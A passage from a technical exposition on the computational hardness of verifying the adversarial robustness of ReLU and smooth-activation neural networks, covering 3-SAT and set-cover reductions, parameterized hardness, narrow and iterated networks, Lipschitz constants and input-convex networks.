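| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

A true clause adds 1/3 and a false clause adds nothing. Without the overflow unit, a clause with three true literals would count three times and could make up for false clauses elsewhere.

Let u be the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. The best 0/1 input then gives (m − u)/3. Soltanalian proves that no fractional input does better, so over the whole cube [0,1]ⁿ

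max g(x) = (m − u)/3.

The formula is satisfiable exactly when u = 0, so the maximum is m/3 if it is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise.

### Why fractional inputs don't help

An input of 0.5 makes both Xᵢ and ¬Xᵢ half true, which is impossible in a true-or-false assignment. If the network gave such inputs a high output, we could no longer use its maximum output to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

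To see that it doesn't, take any x in the cube and round each coordinate to 1 if it is at least 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. Soltanalian's proof adds up the effect of this rounding over the whole formula, but the argument also works for each clause separately.

Suppose first that the rounded assignment makes a clause false. Then all three of its literals had values of at most 1/2 before rounding, so its literal units gave 0 and its overflow unit could only subtract. The clause therefore contributed at most 0 before rounding, and it contributes exactly 0 afterwards.

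Now suppose the rounded assignment makes the clause true. It contributes 1/3 after rounding, so it is enough to show that it never contributed more than 1/3. For a literal with value ℓ, let δ be the distance from ℓ to the nearer of 0 and 1. The literal unit's contribution is then

(2/3) · max(0, ℓ − 1/2) = (ℓ − δ)/3.

If ℓ is at least 1/2, then δ = 1 − ℓ and both sides equal (2ℓ − 1)/3. If ℓ is below 1/2, then δ = ℓ and both sides are 0. Write L for the average of the clause's three literal values and D for the sum of its three distances. The literal units together contribute L − D/3, and the overflow unit subtracts max(0, L − 1/3). Because L − max(0, L − 1/3) is the smaller of L and 1/3, the clause contributes

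min(L, 1/3) − D/3,

which is at most 1/3.

For instance, with literal values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the literal units contribute (2/3)(0.3 + 0.1 + 0) ≈ 0.267 and the overflow unit subtracts about 0.233, leaving 0.033. Rounding the literal values to 1, 1 and 0 raises the clause's contribution to 0.333.

Rounding never lowers any clause's contribution to g, so some corner of the cube attains the maximum. Soltanalian also checked the formula numerically. For 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses, a search through all assignments gave u, and a separate optimiser gave the maximum of the corresponding network. The two agreed to within 10⁻¹⁴.

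### Eight clauses on three variables

A clause on three variables can have eight sign patterns, from (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) to (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃). A formula with all eight clauses is unsatisfiable, because each assignment makes exactly one of them false. Setting all variables to false, for instance, makes only (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) false. So m = 8 and u = 1, and the network has 32 hidden units and a maximum output of 7/3 (about 2.33).

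Replacing (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) with a second copy of (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) gives a satisfiable formula of the same size. Setting all variables to false now satisfies all eight clauses, so the maximum is 8/3, or about 2.67. A threshold of 2.5 lies halfway between the two maxima.

Let a classifier assign the label "low" when the network's output is at most 2.5 and "high" otherwise. The cube [0,1]³ is the l∞ ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). At this midpoint every literal has value 1/2, so the literal units output 0 and each overflow unit outputs 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Both networks output −8/6 = −4/3 there, which gives the label "low". Asking whether any point in the cube is labelled "high" is therefore an ordinary robustness query. The first network is robust on this ball because its output never exceeds 7/3. The second has an adversarial example at (0, 0, 0), where its output is 8/3.

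The same construction works for any formula. The threshold is m/3 − 1/6, halfway between m/3 and (m − 1)/3. The midpoint's output is −m/6, so its label is "low", and the ball contains an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The network has 4m hidden units and can be written down in time roughly proportional to the formula's length. An algorithm that answered every robustness query in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP.

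Rounding the adversarial example also gives a satisfying assignment. Rounding doesn't lower the output, so the rounded point still exceeds the threshold and must satisfy every clause. An attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example quickly whenever one exists would therefore find satisfying assignments just as quickly.

The radius of 1/2, which covers the whole range of the inputs, is only a choice of units. Replacing each xᵢ in the first layer with 1/2 + (x′ᵢ − cᵢ)/(2r) gives the same query for a ball of radius r around the point c. For r = 8/255, the usual radius in image tests, this multiplies the first layer's weights by about 16.

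The theorem concerns only the worst case, and nobody would train a network like the ones built in the reduction. An exact verifier that is fast on trained networks must exploit a property that the constructed networks lack.

### What gradient search does on this network

On Soltanalian's network, PGD amounts to guessing assignments at random. Suppose a variable Xᵢ occurs both plain and negated in the formula, and PGD starts at a random point with xᵢ above 1/2. For each plain occurrence of Xᵢ, the literal unit is active and adds 2/3 to the slope of g in xᵢ, while the overflow unit subtracts at most 1/3. Negated occurrences do not reduce the slope. The slope is therefore positive, and each step increases xᵢ until it reaches 1. By the same argument, a coordinate that starts below 1/2 falls to 0.

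PGD therefore ends at the corner its starting point rounds to, so each random restart tests one random assignment. This works well enough with three variables, because one start in eight leads to (0, 0, 0). But if a formula has 100 variables and only one satisfying assignment, each restart succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹.

PGD does even worse when it starts at the centre of the ball. In the satisfiable eight-clause network, each variable occurs three times plain and five times negated. At the centre, the literal units are inactive and only the overflow units have a slope, which points towards larger values of every xᵢ. PGD therefore moves to (1, 1, 1), where both copies of (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) are false and the output is 2. This corner has the lowest output of any corner and is diagonally opposite the adversarial example.

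### Finding an adversarial example and excluding one

Running the second eight-clause network once confirms that (0, 0, 0) is an adversarial example. Showing that the first network has none required the rounding proof and a check of all eight corners. For n variables, the same argument requires checking 2ⁿ corners.

Some robust balls have much shorter proofs. Suppose a formula with 1,000 variables contains all eight clauses on three of them, one for each choice of which variables to negate. Listing those eight clauses proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, so the corresponding ball is robust. But nobody knows a kind of proof that is short for every unsatisfiable formula. Each formula's network is robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so short certificates for all robust balls would give short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas, and NP would equal coNP.

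Some verifiers write out a proof when they certify a ball. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the proofs that the verifier Marabou produces. Each proof is a tree, and each branching splits the problem into two cases, such as a hidden unit being active or inactive. At each leaf, the remaining linear constraints contradict one another. According to *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), each leaf comes with a Farkas vector, a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into an obvious contradiction. For example, if the constraints are a ≤ 1, b ≤ 1 and a + b ≥ 3, the multipliers 1, 1 and 1 combine them into 3 ≤ 2. Each leaf is quick to check, but the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so even a small network can need a proof that takes a lot of memory.

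This also affects how far users can trust a verifier. They can detect a false adversarial example from a buggy verifier by running the network once, but they may not notice a false report that a ball is robust unless someone finds an adversarial example by other means or planted one in advance, as in SoundnessBench.

### The first hardness proof and its repair

The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues also started from 3-SAT. It was part of the work that introduced Reluplex, an early exact verifier. The proof concerns a more general question than robustness: can a network produce an output satisfying some linear constraints, given an input satisfying others? Sälzer and Lange call this reachability. In the 2017 network, a clause contributes

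1 − max(0, 1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)),

which is 1 if at least one literal has value 1, and 0 if all three have value 0. The query asks for an input at which these contributions add up to m, the number of clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The trouble is fractional inputs. Linear constraints can keep an input between 0 and 1, but cannot force it to be one or the other. Katz and colleagues therefore added a gadget to each input, computing

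max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that this holds only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange refuted this with the input x = 2ε, where the gadget outputs 0 and so meets the requirement. In fact every x from 0 to 1 meets it.

If every input is 1/2, the three literals in each clause add up to 3/2, so each clause contributes 1 and the total is m. Every gadget outputs 0, which the query allows. The query's answer is therefore yes for every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones, so the 2017 reduction as written does not prove that the query is as hard as 3-SAT.

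Sälzer and Lange nonetheless saw "no reason to doubt" the theorem itself, and a small change to the gadget repairs the proof. Their replacement computes

max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2 and is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. The query requires it to be exactly zero. Sälzer and Lange also report that Katz and colleagues repaired the gadget themselves in a 2021 version of their paper, in a slightly different way, but left the gap in the argument for membership in NP. A separate hardness proof by Ruan and colleagues had a related flaw. It treated all negative numbers as "false", although −3 and −1 behave differently once the network adds 2 to them.

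### One hidden layer is enough

Sälzer and Lange then simplified the network to a single hidden layer of 2n + m units, with output

g(x) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ max(0, 1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)),

where the first sum runs over the inputs and the second over the clauses. Two ReLU units compute each absolute value. Over the cube, the first sum is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. The second sum is never negative, and at a 0/1 input it is zero only if every clause is true. So the output can equal n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

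As stated, this is a reachability question, because it asks whether the output can equal n/2. It becomes a robustness query because unsatisfiable formulas leave a gap below n/2. If the formula is unsatisfiable, rounding any x leaves some clause false. Let D be the sum of the distances from that clause's three inputs to their rounded values. The first sum is at least D below n/2. The clause's three literal values add up to D, so the clause subtracts at least 1 − D from the output. The output is therefore at least 1 below n/2. A threshold of n/2 − 1/2 separates satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, and the output at the midpoint is 0, which is below the threshold.

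Soltanalian's network also has one hidden layer, but unlike Sälzer and Lange's, its output counts the false clauses. When the unsatisfiable eight-clause formula is repeated k times on the same three variables, every assignment leaves k clauses false. Sälzer and Lange's network then outputs 1/2 at the input (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), only 1 below the satisfiable value of 3/2, however large k is. Soltanalian's network outputs at most 7k/3, which is k/3 below the satisfiable value of 8k/3. A larger gap makes the reduction less sensitive to small errors in the weights or in the verifier's answer.

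Reachability also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias must be 0, one positive number or one negative number, for any choice of the two nonzero numbers. Sälzer and Lange proved this using a network with eight layers.

### Robustness problems as coNP-complete problems

Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, listed four related properties of ReLU networks as coNP-complete under l∞. Classification robustness means that the label stays the same throughout the ball. Standard robustness means that the output moves by no more than a fixed amount. Lipschitz robustness limits the change in output to a constant L times the distance the input moves. Network equivalence means that two networks compute the same function.

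The list is correct, but two of its hardness proofs need some care. For classification robustness, Wurm reduces from network equivalence by subtracting one network's outputs from the other's and asking whether the difference is zero everywhere. This requires a ball of infinite radius, which Wurm's definitions allow but nobody uses in practice. The reduction also has to count a tie between classes as leaving the label unchanged. Soltanalian's network avoids both issues because it uses a radius of 1/2 and has no ties that matter at the threshold.

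The proof for Lipschitz robustness has an error. It uses a network that adds up one value per clause, each capped at 1, and outputs 0 at the midpoint of the cube. Wurm sets L = 2m − 1 for m clauses, assuming that the output grows at a steady rate from the midpoint to the corners. The eight-clause formula is unsatisfiable, so its network should pass the test with L = 15. But moving all three inputs from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output from 0 to 2.4, a slope of 24, so the network fails.

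Subtracting m − 1 from the output and applying one more ReLU fixes this problem. The new output is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, it reaches 1 at some corner, at distance 1/2 from the midpoint. With L = 1, the network now fails the test exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Wurm used the same kind of clipped output in 2026 to prove hardness for other properties, such as whether a secret input can affect the output.

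The choice of norm changes the proofs more than the conclusions. Wurm's argument for membership in coNP covers l1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and l∞, because linear inequalities describe those balls, but Wurm notes that it fails for l2. For classification robustness under l2, a checker given the activation pattern can instead find the misclassified point nearest to the centre by solving a convex quadratic program in polynomial time.

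Finding an adversarial example is also hard in the l2 norm. Wurm transfers hardness between norms by adding layers at the front of the network that pull every input into a smaller region. A simple version of this works for the 3-SAT network. It replaces each input x with max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), which clips x to the range from 0 to 1. Any l2 ball that is centered at the cube's midpoint and contains the cube then has an adversarial example exactly when the cube does. An exact certificate for an ordinary ReLU network is therefore just as hard to compute in the l2 norm, the norm for which Cohen and colleagues proved their smoothing guarantee.

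## Hardness of approximate answers and of restricted networks

The 3-SAT reduction leaves open whether a fast algorithm could answer robustness queries approximately, or exactly for some simpler class of networks. Most of the obvious simplifications are also hard, although a few special cases are tractable.

### Approximating the radius

A user may accept an approximate value for r₀, the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. An approximation algorithm with factor α returns a certified radius r between r₀/α and r₀. If α is 2 and the algorithm returns 0.3, then r₀ is between 0.3 and 0.6.

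Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) showed in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate robustness in the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the input, within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n. Here n grows with the size of the network, and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. The value of ln n is about 6.9 for n = 1,000 and 13.8 for n = 1,000,000.

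The proof starts from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a list that together contain every element. Earlier work had shown that approximating this number within (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard, where n is the number of elements. The network has one input u for each of the d sets, and an input near 1 means that the set is chosen. Each input goes through the function

t(u) = max(0, u − 1 + 1/d) − max(0, 1/d − u),

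which is −1/d at u = 0 and positive only when u exceeds 1 − 1/d. For each element, the network takes the largest t among the sets that contain it. Its output is the smallest of these values. ReLU units can compute both operations, since the larger of a and b is a + max(0, b − a). The output is positive exactly when the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − 1/d cover every element.

At the all-zero input, the output is −1/d. To make it positive, an attacker has to raise the inputs for every set in some cover above 1 − 1/d, and the l1 norm adds up these increases. If the smallest cover has k sets, the adversarial examples therefore begin at distance k(1 − 1/d). For example, with the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, d = 3. Only the first set contains 1 and only the last contains 4, so the smallest cover has two sets and the distance is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. An algorithm that approximated this distance would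 approximate k almost equally well.

Weng and colleagues describe n as the number of neurons, but in the proof it is the number of elements. The network needs more ReLU units than elements, by up to a polynomial factor, so in terms of ReLU units the theorem rules out an approximation factor of some constant times the logarithm. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and on small trained networks the fast bounds in the same paper came within a factor of two or three of the exact distance.

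The proof doesn't carry over to the l∞ norm, under which raising every input costs no more than raising one.

### One hidden layer

The 3-SAT networks in the previous section had only one hidden layer. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, checking an upper limit on a single output is coNP-hard over any set of inputs that contains a small ball. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on which such set is chosen, and it holds for every perturbation ball of positive radius and for the whole input space.

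They reduce from a problem about graphs whose edges have positive or negative whole-number weights. A cut splits the nodes into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether some cut has positive weight is NP-complete. The network has one input per node and the output

φ(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the edges and two ReLU units compute each absolute value. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is the weight of the cut.

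For any other input, the output can be computed by sorting the values. Each gap between neighbouring values separates the nodes above it from the nodes below, and it adds its width times the weight of that cut to the output. Suppose a graph has three nodes with w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −3, and the input is (3, 1, 0). The gap from 0 to 1 separates node 3 from the others and adds 1 × (−4). The gap from 1 to 3 separates node 1 from the others and adds 2 × 1, so the output is −2. Because the widths are never negative, the output is never positive if no cut has positive weight.

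Doubling or halving every input doubles or halves the output. So if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to zero, which is why the size and shape of the region don't matter.

A small addition to this network rules out approximating the radius within any fixed factor, and under l∞ as well. Let

g(x) = φ(x) + max(0, x₁ − M)

for a large number M, and let the label change when g exceeds 1/2. At the all-zero input g is 0. If some cut has positive weight, that weight is at least 1, so giving the two groups the values 1/2 and −1/2 produces an adversarial example at l∞ distance 1/2. If no cut has positive weight, g can exceed 1/2 only where x₁ is above M + 1/2. An algorithm that approximated the radius within a factor of 2M would distinguish the two cases and so solve an NP-complete problem. With M equal to a million, the factor is two million, and the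 network has only one more hidden unit than before. The argument also works for l1 and l2 with a larger M.

The problem also has a geometric form. A zonotope is the set of all sums that can be made by multiplying each vector in a list by a number from 0 to 1 and adding the results. In a one-layer network without constant terms, the units with positive output weights define one zonotope and those with negative output weights define another. The network's output is positive for some input exactly when the first zonotope is not contained in the second. Froese and colleagues point out that Kulmburg and Althoff had shown in 2021 that checking this containment is coNP-hard, so the hardness of one-layer verification also follows from that earlier result.

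### Few inputs

In these reductions, the network has one input for every set or graph node, so we can conclude little from them about networks with few inputs. Weng and colleagues mention one such network, with five inputs and 300 hidden units, on which the exact verifier Reluplex could take a few hours per query.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can list its linear pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, do this one hidden layer at a time. The algorithm starts with the whole input space as a single piece. Within a piece, each unit of the next layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. Since n flat boundaries divide d-dimensional space into at most about nᵈ cells, each hidden layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most about nᵈ. The output counts as a layer here, so a network with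 l layers has l − 1 hidden ones and at most about n^((l−1)d) pieces. The verifier then solves a linear program for each piece.

The table below uses n = 100 and l = 2. The third column gives the exact maximum number of pieces, which is the number of ways to choose at most d of the 100 units. The last column assumes 1,000 linear programs are solved per second.

| Inputs d | nᵈ | Most pieces possible | Time to check them all |
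|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 79,375,496 | 22 hours |
| 20 | 10⁴⁰ | about 7 × 10²⁰ | 22 billion years |

If d and l are fixed, exact verification is tractable in the sense that its running time is polynomial in n, but d appears in the exponent.

### Can the dimension leave the exponent?

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in f(d) · Nᶜ steps, where N is the size of the instance, c is a constant, and f is any function of d. Extra inputs may make the algorithm much slower, but they don't raise the exponent of N. For N = 1,000 and d = 20, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ · N² steps needs about 10¹², while one that takes Nᵈ steps needs 10⁶⁰.

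Such an algorithm does exist for a related question, whether a ReLU layer is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. In 2024, Froese and colleagues showed how to decide this in (d + 1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial. Their algorithm searches for a region where the active units carry too little information to recover the input. The search goes at most d steps deep and tries at most d + 1 candidate units at each step, so the factor (d + 1)ᵈ is only 7,776 for d = 5. It was reasonable to hope for a similar algorithm for verification, but whether one exists was still open in 2025.

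In a 2026 paper, Froese and colleagues give strong evidence against it by proving that verification with one hidden layer is W[1]-hard in d. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore yield one for the first section's problem of finding k mutual friends, with k as the parameter. Nobody knows how to solve that problem without letting the exponent in the running time grow with k, and complexity theorists widely believe that it can't be done.

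For this purpose the reduction must produce a network with few inputs. It therefore uses a version of the problem in which the people are divided into k groups and the goal is to find one person from each group such that all k are friends with each other. This version is also W[1]-hard. The network has one input per group, however many people each group contains.

The construction gives each person a whole number so that no two pairs have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 work, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The network's output is a sum of narrow spikes. Each spike rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and can be made with three ReLU units.

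- Each person has a spike where their group's input equals their number.
- Each pair of friends from different groups has a spike where the sum of the two groups' inputs equals the sum of the friends' numbers.

Suppose the groups are {1, 2}, {4, 8} and {13, 21}, and persons 1, 4 and 13 are friends. At the input (1, 4, 13), the three person spikes and the three friendship spikes are all at their peaks, so the output is 6. If 1 and 13 were not friends, the output there would be 5.

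In general, each group contributes at most 1 and each pair of groups contributes at most 1, so the output is at most k + k(k − 1)/2. It reaches this maximum if the k friends exist and otherwise stays at least 1 lower. Fractional inputs can't reduce this difference, because a person's spike extends only 1/8 to either side. If every input is on some person's spike, the sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of those people's numbers. A friendship spike extends 1/4 to either side and different sums are at least 1 apart, so only the spike for those two people can contribute.

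This becomes a verification query if we set the threshold halfway across the gap and choose a large enough box of inputs. Restricting the network to simple weights doesn't make the problem easier either, since each hidden unit already has at most two inputs and moderately sized weights.

Verification gets harder as networks get deeper. With l layers, it is W[l − 1]-hard, and researchers believe the classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain progressively harder problems.

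### How close enumeration is to optimal

W[1]-hardness implies that the exponent probably has to grow with d, but not how fast. To estimate the growth rate, Froese and colleagues use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. This hypothesis is stronger than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm with 2^√n steps.

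Under the hypothesis, the running time for finding k mutual friends must have an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. The reduction turns k groups into k inputs, or k + 1 in a variant without constant terms, so the exponent for verification must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d. In this sense, listing the linear pieces is essentially the best possible method.

"Essentially" leaves room for a large practical improvement. The theorem doesn't exclude an algorithm that takes n^(d/2) steps, which for n = 100 and d = 20 would reduce 10⁴⁰ steps to 10²⁰. The paper lists whether such an algorithm exists as an open question. The lower bound on the exponent also depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is unproved. The proofs of NP-hardness and W[1]-hardness do not use this hypothesis.

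The worst case also doesn't describe every small network. The 300 hidden units in the five-input example form six layers of 50, for which n^((l−1)d) is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. Reluplex took hours, so it clearly visited far fewer pieces than that.

Froese and colleagues prove that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input (d = 1), provided the number of layers can grow, so a small d no longer helps when depth is unrestricted. A single input can encode k choices, each from n options, as the k digits of a number in base n. Successive hidden layers can extract one digit at a time, and later layers then check whether the choices satisfy a logical formula.

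### Narrow networks

The single-input networks in that proof have many hidden units in each layer. The problem is easier for networks with only one unit per layer, because their output is monotone in the input and has polynomially many linear pieces.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete again at width 4, for networks that take one number between 0 and 1. In the reduction from 3-SAT, the number of layers grows polynomially with the size of the formula. The depth has to grow because a network with fixed width and depth has a fixed number of hidden units, and so a fixed number of activation patterns to check. The reduction therefore still needs many hidden units, but puts them in many narrow layers instead of one wide one. Widths 2 and 3 remain open for arbitrary inputs between 0 and 1.

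The reduction stores a whole truth assignment in the input x. It writes x in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment (true, false, true) becomes

1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 29/64.

Ordinary binary digits wouldn't work, because the first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and a ReLU network computes only continuous functions. With the digits 1 and 3, the first digit is 1 for numbers from 1/4 to 1/2 and 3 for numbers from 3/4 to 1. The function

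4 · max(0, x − 1/2) − 4 · max(0, x − 3/4)

is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second, and it does all its climbing in the gap between them. The network reads a digit, shifts the rest of the number to the left, and repeats.

A verifier has to consider every x between 0 and 1, and most of these numbers are invalid codes because they contain digits other than 1 and 3. An invalid x might make the network indicate that the formula is satisfied when no satisfying assignment exists. A small subnetwork of width 2 detects these inputs. After n repetitions, its output is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. The main network carries this error value in one extra unit per layer, which increases the width from 3 to 4. If the verifier considers only valid codes, width 3 is enough for NP-completeness.

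### Running a narrow network repeatedly

A classifier runs its network once on each input, but some systems apply a network repeatedly to its own output, for example when a neural controller steers a machine over many time steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) covers the problem of deciding whether this repetition ever takes some starting point in a given box into a second box. The network has width 4 and maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four numbers in the same range.

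The answer depends on how the query limits the number of steps T:

- If T is written as a string of T marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If T is written in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. One more binary digit doubles the number of steps, and NEXP is the counterpart of NP for proofs that take exponential time to check.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm answers every query correctly, however long it runs.

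The binary case is intractable without any unproved assumption, because mathematicians have proved that NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network uses four numbers. The first stores the tape to the left of the machine's current position, the second stores the machine's state and the rest of the tape, and the third is working space. The fourth is a flag that becomes positive when the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. Deciding whether the network reaches a box then means deciding whether a program halts.

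For an ordinary classifier, only the NP-complete case matters. Running the network T times is the same as running one network T times as deep, and the size of that deeper network grows linearly with T, as does the length of T written in unary. Robustness of a ReLU classifier is therefore always decidable. The undecidability result applies to systems that may run their network indefinitely.

### Smooth activations and numerical tolerance

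Many networks replace max(0, z) with a smooth function such as tanh, the sigmoid or GELU. Smoothness helps gradient methods, but it makes the complexity of exact verification harder to classify. If a ReLU network has an adversarial example, it has one short enough to write down as a proof, but this isn't guaranteed for networks with smooth functions.

Hidden units that square their input let a network multiply, because xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. Questions about such a network can therefore contain arbitrary polynomial equations. The complexity class for these questions is ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, which contains the problems that reduce to asking whether any real numbers satisfy given polynomial equations and inequalities. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, explain that ∃ℝ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE,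 the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

A solution may involve irrational numbers such as √2, so we can't always write it down as a proof. Schaefer and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at least some whole number k. This problem is in ∃ℝ, but nobody has shown that it is in NP.

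In their October paper, Bournez and colleagues cite earlier proofs of ∃ℝ-hardness for networks with certain polynomial-based or analytic activations. For tanh and similar functions, exact queries may fall outside even ∃ℝ because they involve exponentials as well as polynomials. According to the November paper by Bournez and colleagues, whether any algorithm can decide all such queries depends on contested mathematical hypotheses.

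The usual remedy is to allow a numerical tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. It can give either answer for cases in between.

With this tolerance, a checker no longer needs exact arithmetic, because it can evaluate the network on a rounded input and keep the error below δ. This places the problem in NP. Bournez and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete at width 6 for tanh, the sigmoid, GELU and most other common activations, again with no limit on depth. The two units beyond width 4 let the smooth network approximate a ReLU network closely enough for the hardness to carry over.

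### Lipschitz constants

A verifier could bound how fast the network's output changes instead of searching the ball. The Lipschitz constant L of a score is the greatest ratio of the change in the score to the distance the input moves. If the score at x₀ is m and the label changes when the score reaches zero, no input closer than m/L to x₀ can have a different label.

When distances are measured in l2, L for a ReLU network is the l2 length of the longest gradient on any linear piece. The two-unit network from the first section has the score 1 + max(0, x₁) − 2·max(0, x₂) and the gradients (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, −2). The longest gradient has length √5, or about 2.24. At (−1, −1) the score is 1, so this method certifies a radius of 1/√5, or about 0.45, while the exact radius is 1.5.

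So even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a conservative certificate, and it is also hard to compute. Froese and colleagues prove that computing it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer for every lp norm, extending a 2018 result by Virmaux and Scaman for l2. The problem is also W[1]-hard when parameterized by the number of inputs.

The proof reuses the network of spikes from the friends problem. Let T = k + k(k − 1)/2 be the network's maximum output. The proof adds an input y that shifts all the other inputs by T times y. If k mutual friends exist, some point lies on the rising side of T spikes at once, and a change in y raises the output along all of them. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 8T². Otherwise, at every point, at least one spike is missing, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. For three groups, T is 6 and the two bounds are 288 and 280.

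For networks with two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant to within any multiplicative factor unless P = NP. Passing the output f(x) of a one-layer network through one more ReLU unit gives max(0, f(x)). If f is never positive, the new output is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If f is positive somewhere, the constant is greater than 0, since these networks also have inputs where f is not positive. Any multiplicative approximation must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether f is ever positive.

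A sound certificate needs only an upper bound on L, and multiplying the bounds for each layer gives one quickly. Weng and colleagues found that the resulting radii were often close to zero for deep networks, although training a network to have a small Lipschitz constant can help.

### What remains tractable

Fast algorithms exist for networks with width 1 or with fixed depth and few inputs, and also for some narrower questions. They can decide in polynomial time whether a network with one hidden layer outputs zero everywhere, or whether it computes a convex function. Froese and colleagues show that both questions become hard with two hidden layers.

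Input-convex networks are a more useful exception. Their weights after the first layer are all non-negative, which makes the score a convex function of the input. Suppose a positive score means label A and any other score means label B. To check an input with label A, a verifier must find the lowest score in the ball. For l1 and l∞ balls, it can do this by solving a single linear program, however many hidden units the network has.

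To check an input with label B, the verifier needs the highest score in the ball. Because the score is a convex function, it reaches its maximum at a corner. An l1 ball in d dimensions has 2d corners, so the verifier can run the network on each one. An l∞ ball has 2ᵈ corners, so this method becomes impractical as the input dimension d grows.

The Lipschitz constants of input-convex networks follow a similar pattern. Froese and colleagues compute the constant for l1 distances with 2d linear programs and the constant for l∞ distances with 2ᵈ. For l2 distances, three independent papers in 2026 showed that computing the constant exactly is W[1]-hard in d. Approximation is easier here, unlike in the general case. For networks with one hidden layer, algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the constant, and their running time does not raise the network's size to a power that depends on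 d.

Input-convexity also limits what a network can express. The inputs with label B form a convex set, so every point on the line segment between two inputs with label B also has label B.

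## Random weights, planted backdoors and robust training

All the hardness proofs so far use networks that are built by hand, rather than trained, to encode a formula, a graph or a list of sets. Trained weights start random and adapt to data, so the hard cases may never come up in practice. The simplex method for linear programs is an encouraging precedent because it takes exponential time on some specially built programs but is fast on nearly all the ones people want to solve. No theorem fully answers this objection, but several results narrow the ways it could be right.

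### Adding noise to the weights

One version of the objection is that the 3-SAT networks are fragile. Their weights are exact fractions such as 1/3 and 2/3, and the difficulty may depend on these fractions cancelling perfectly. If so, a small random change to every weight would make a hard network easy.

Smoothed complexity analysis, which Spielman and Teng used to explain why the simplex method is fast, tests this idea. An adversary picks the worst network they can find, random noise changes every weight slightly, once, and the verifier must then give an exact answer for the noisy network. The running time is averaged over the noise but not over the adversary's choice. Despite the name, this analysis is unrelated to randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the inputs rather than the weights.

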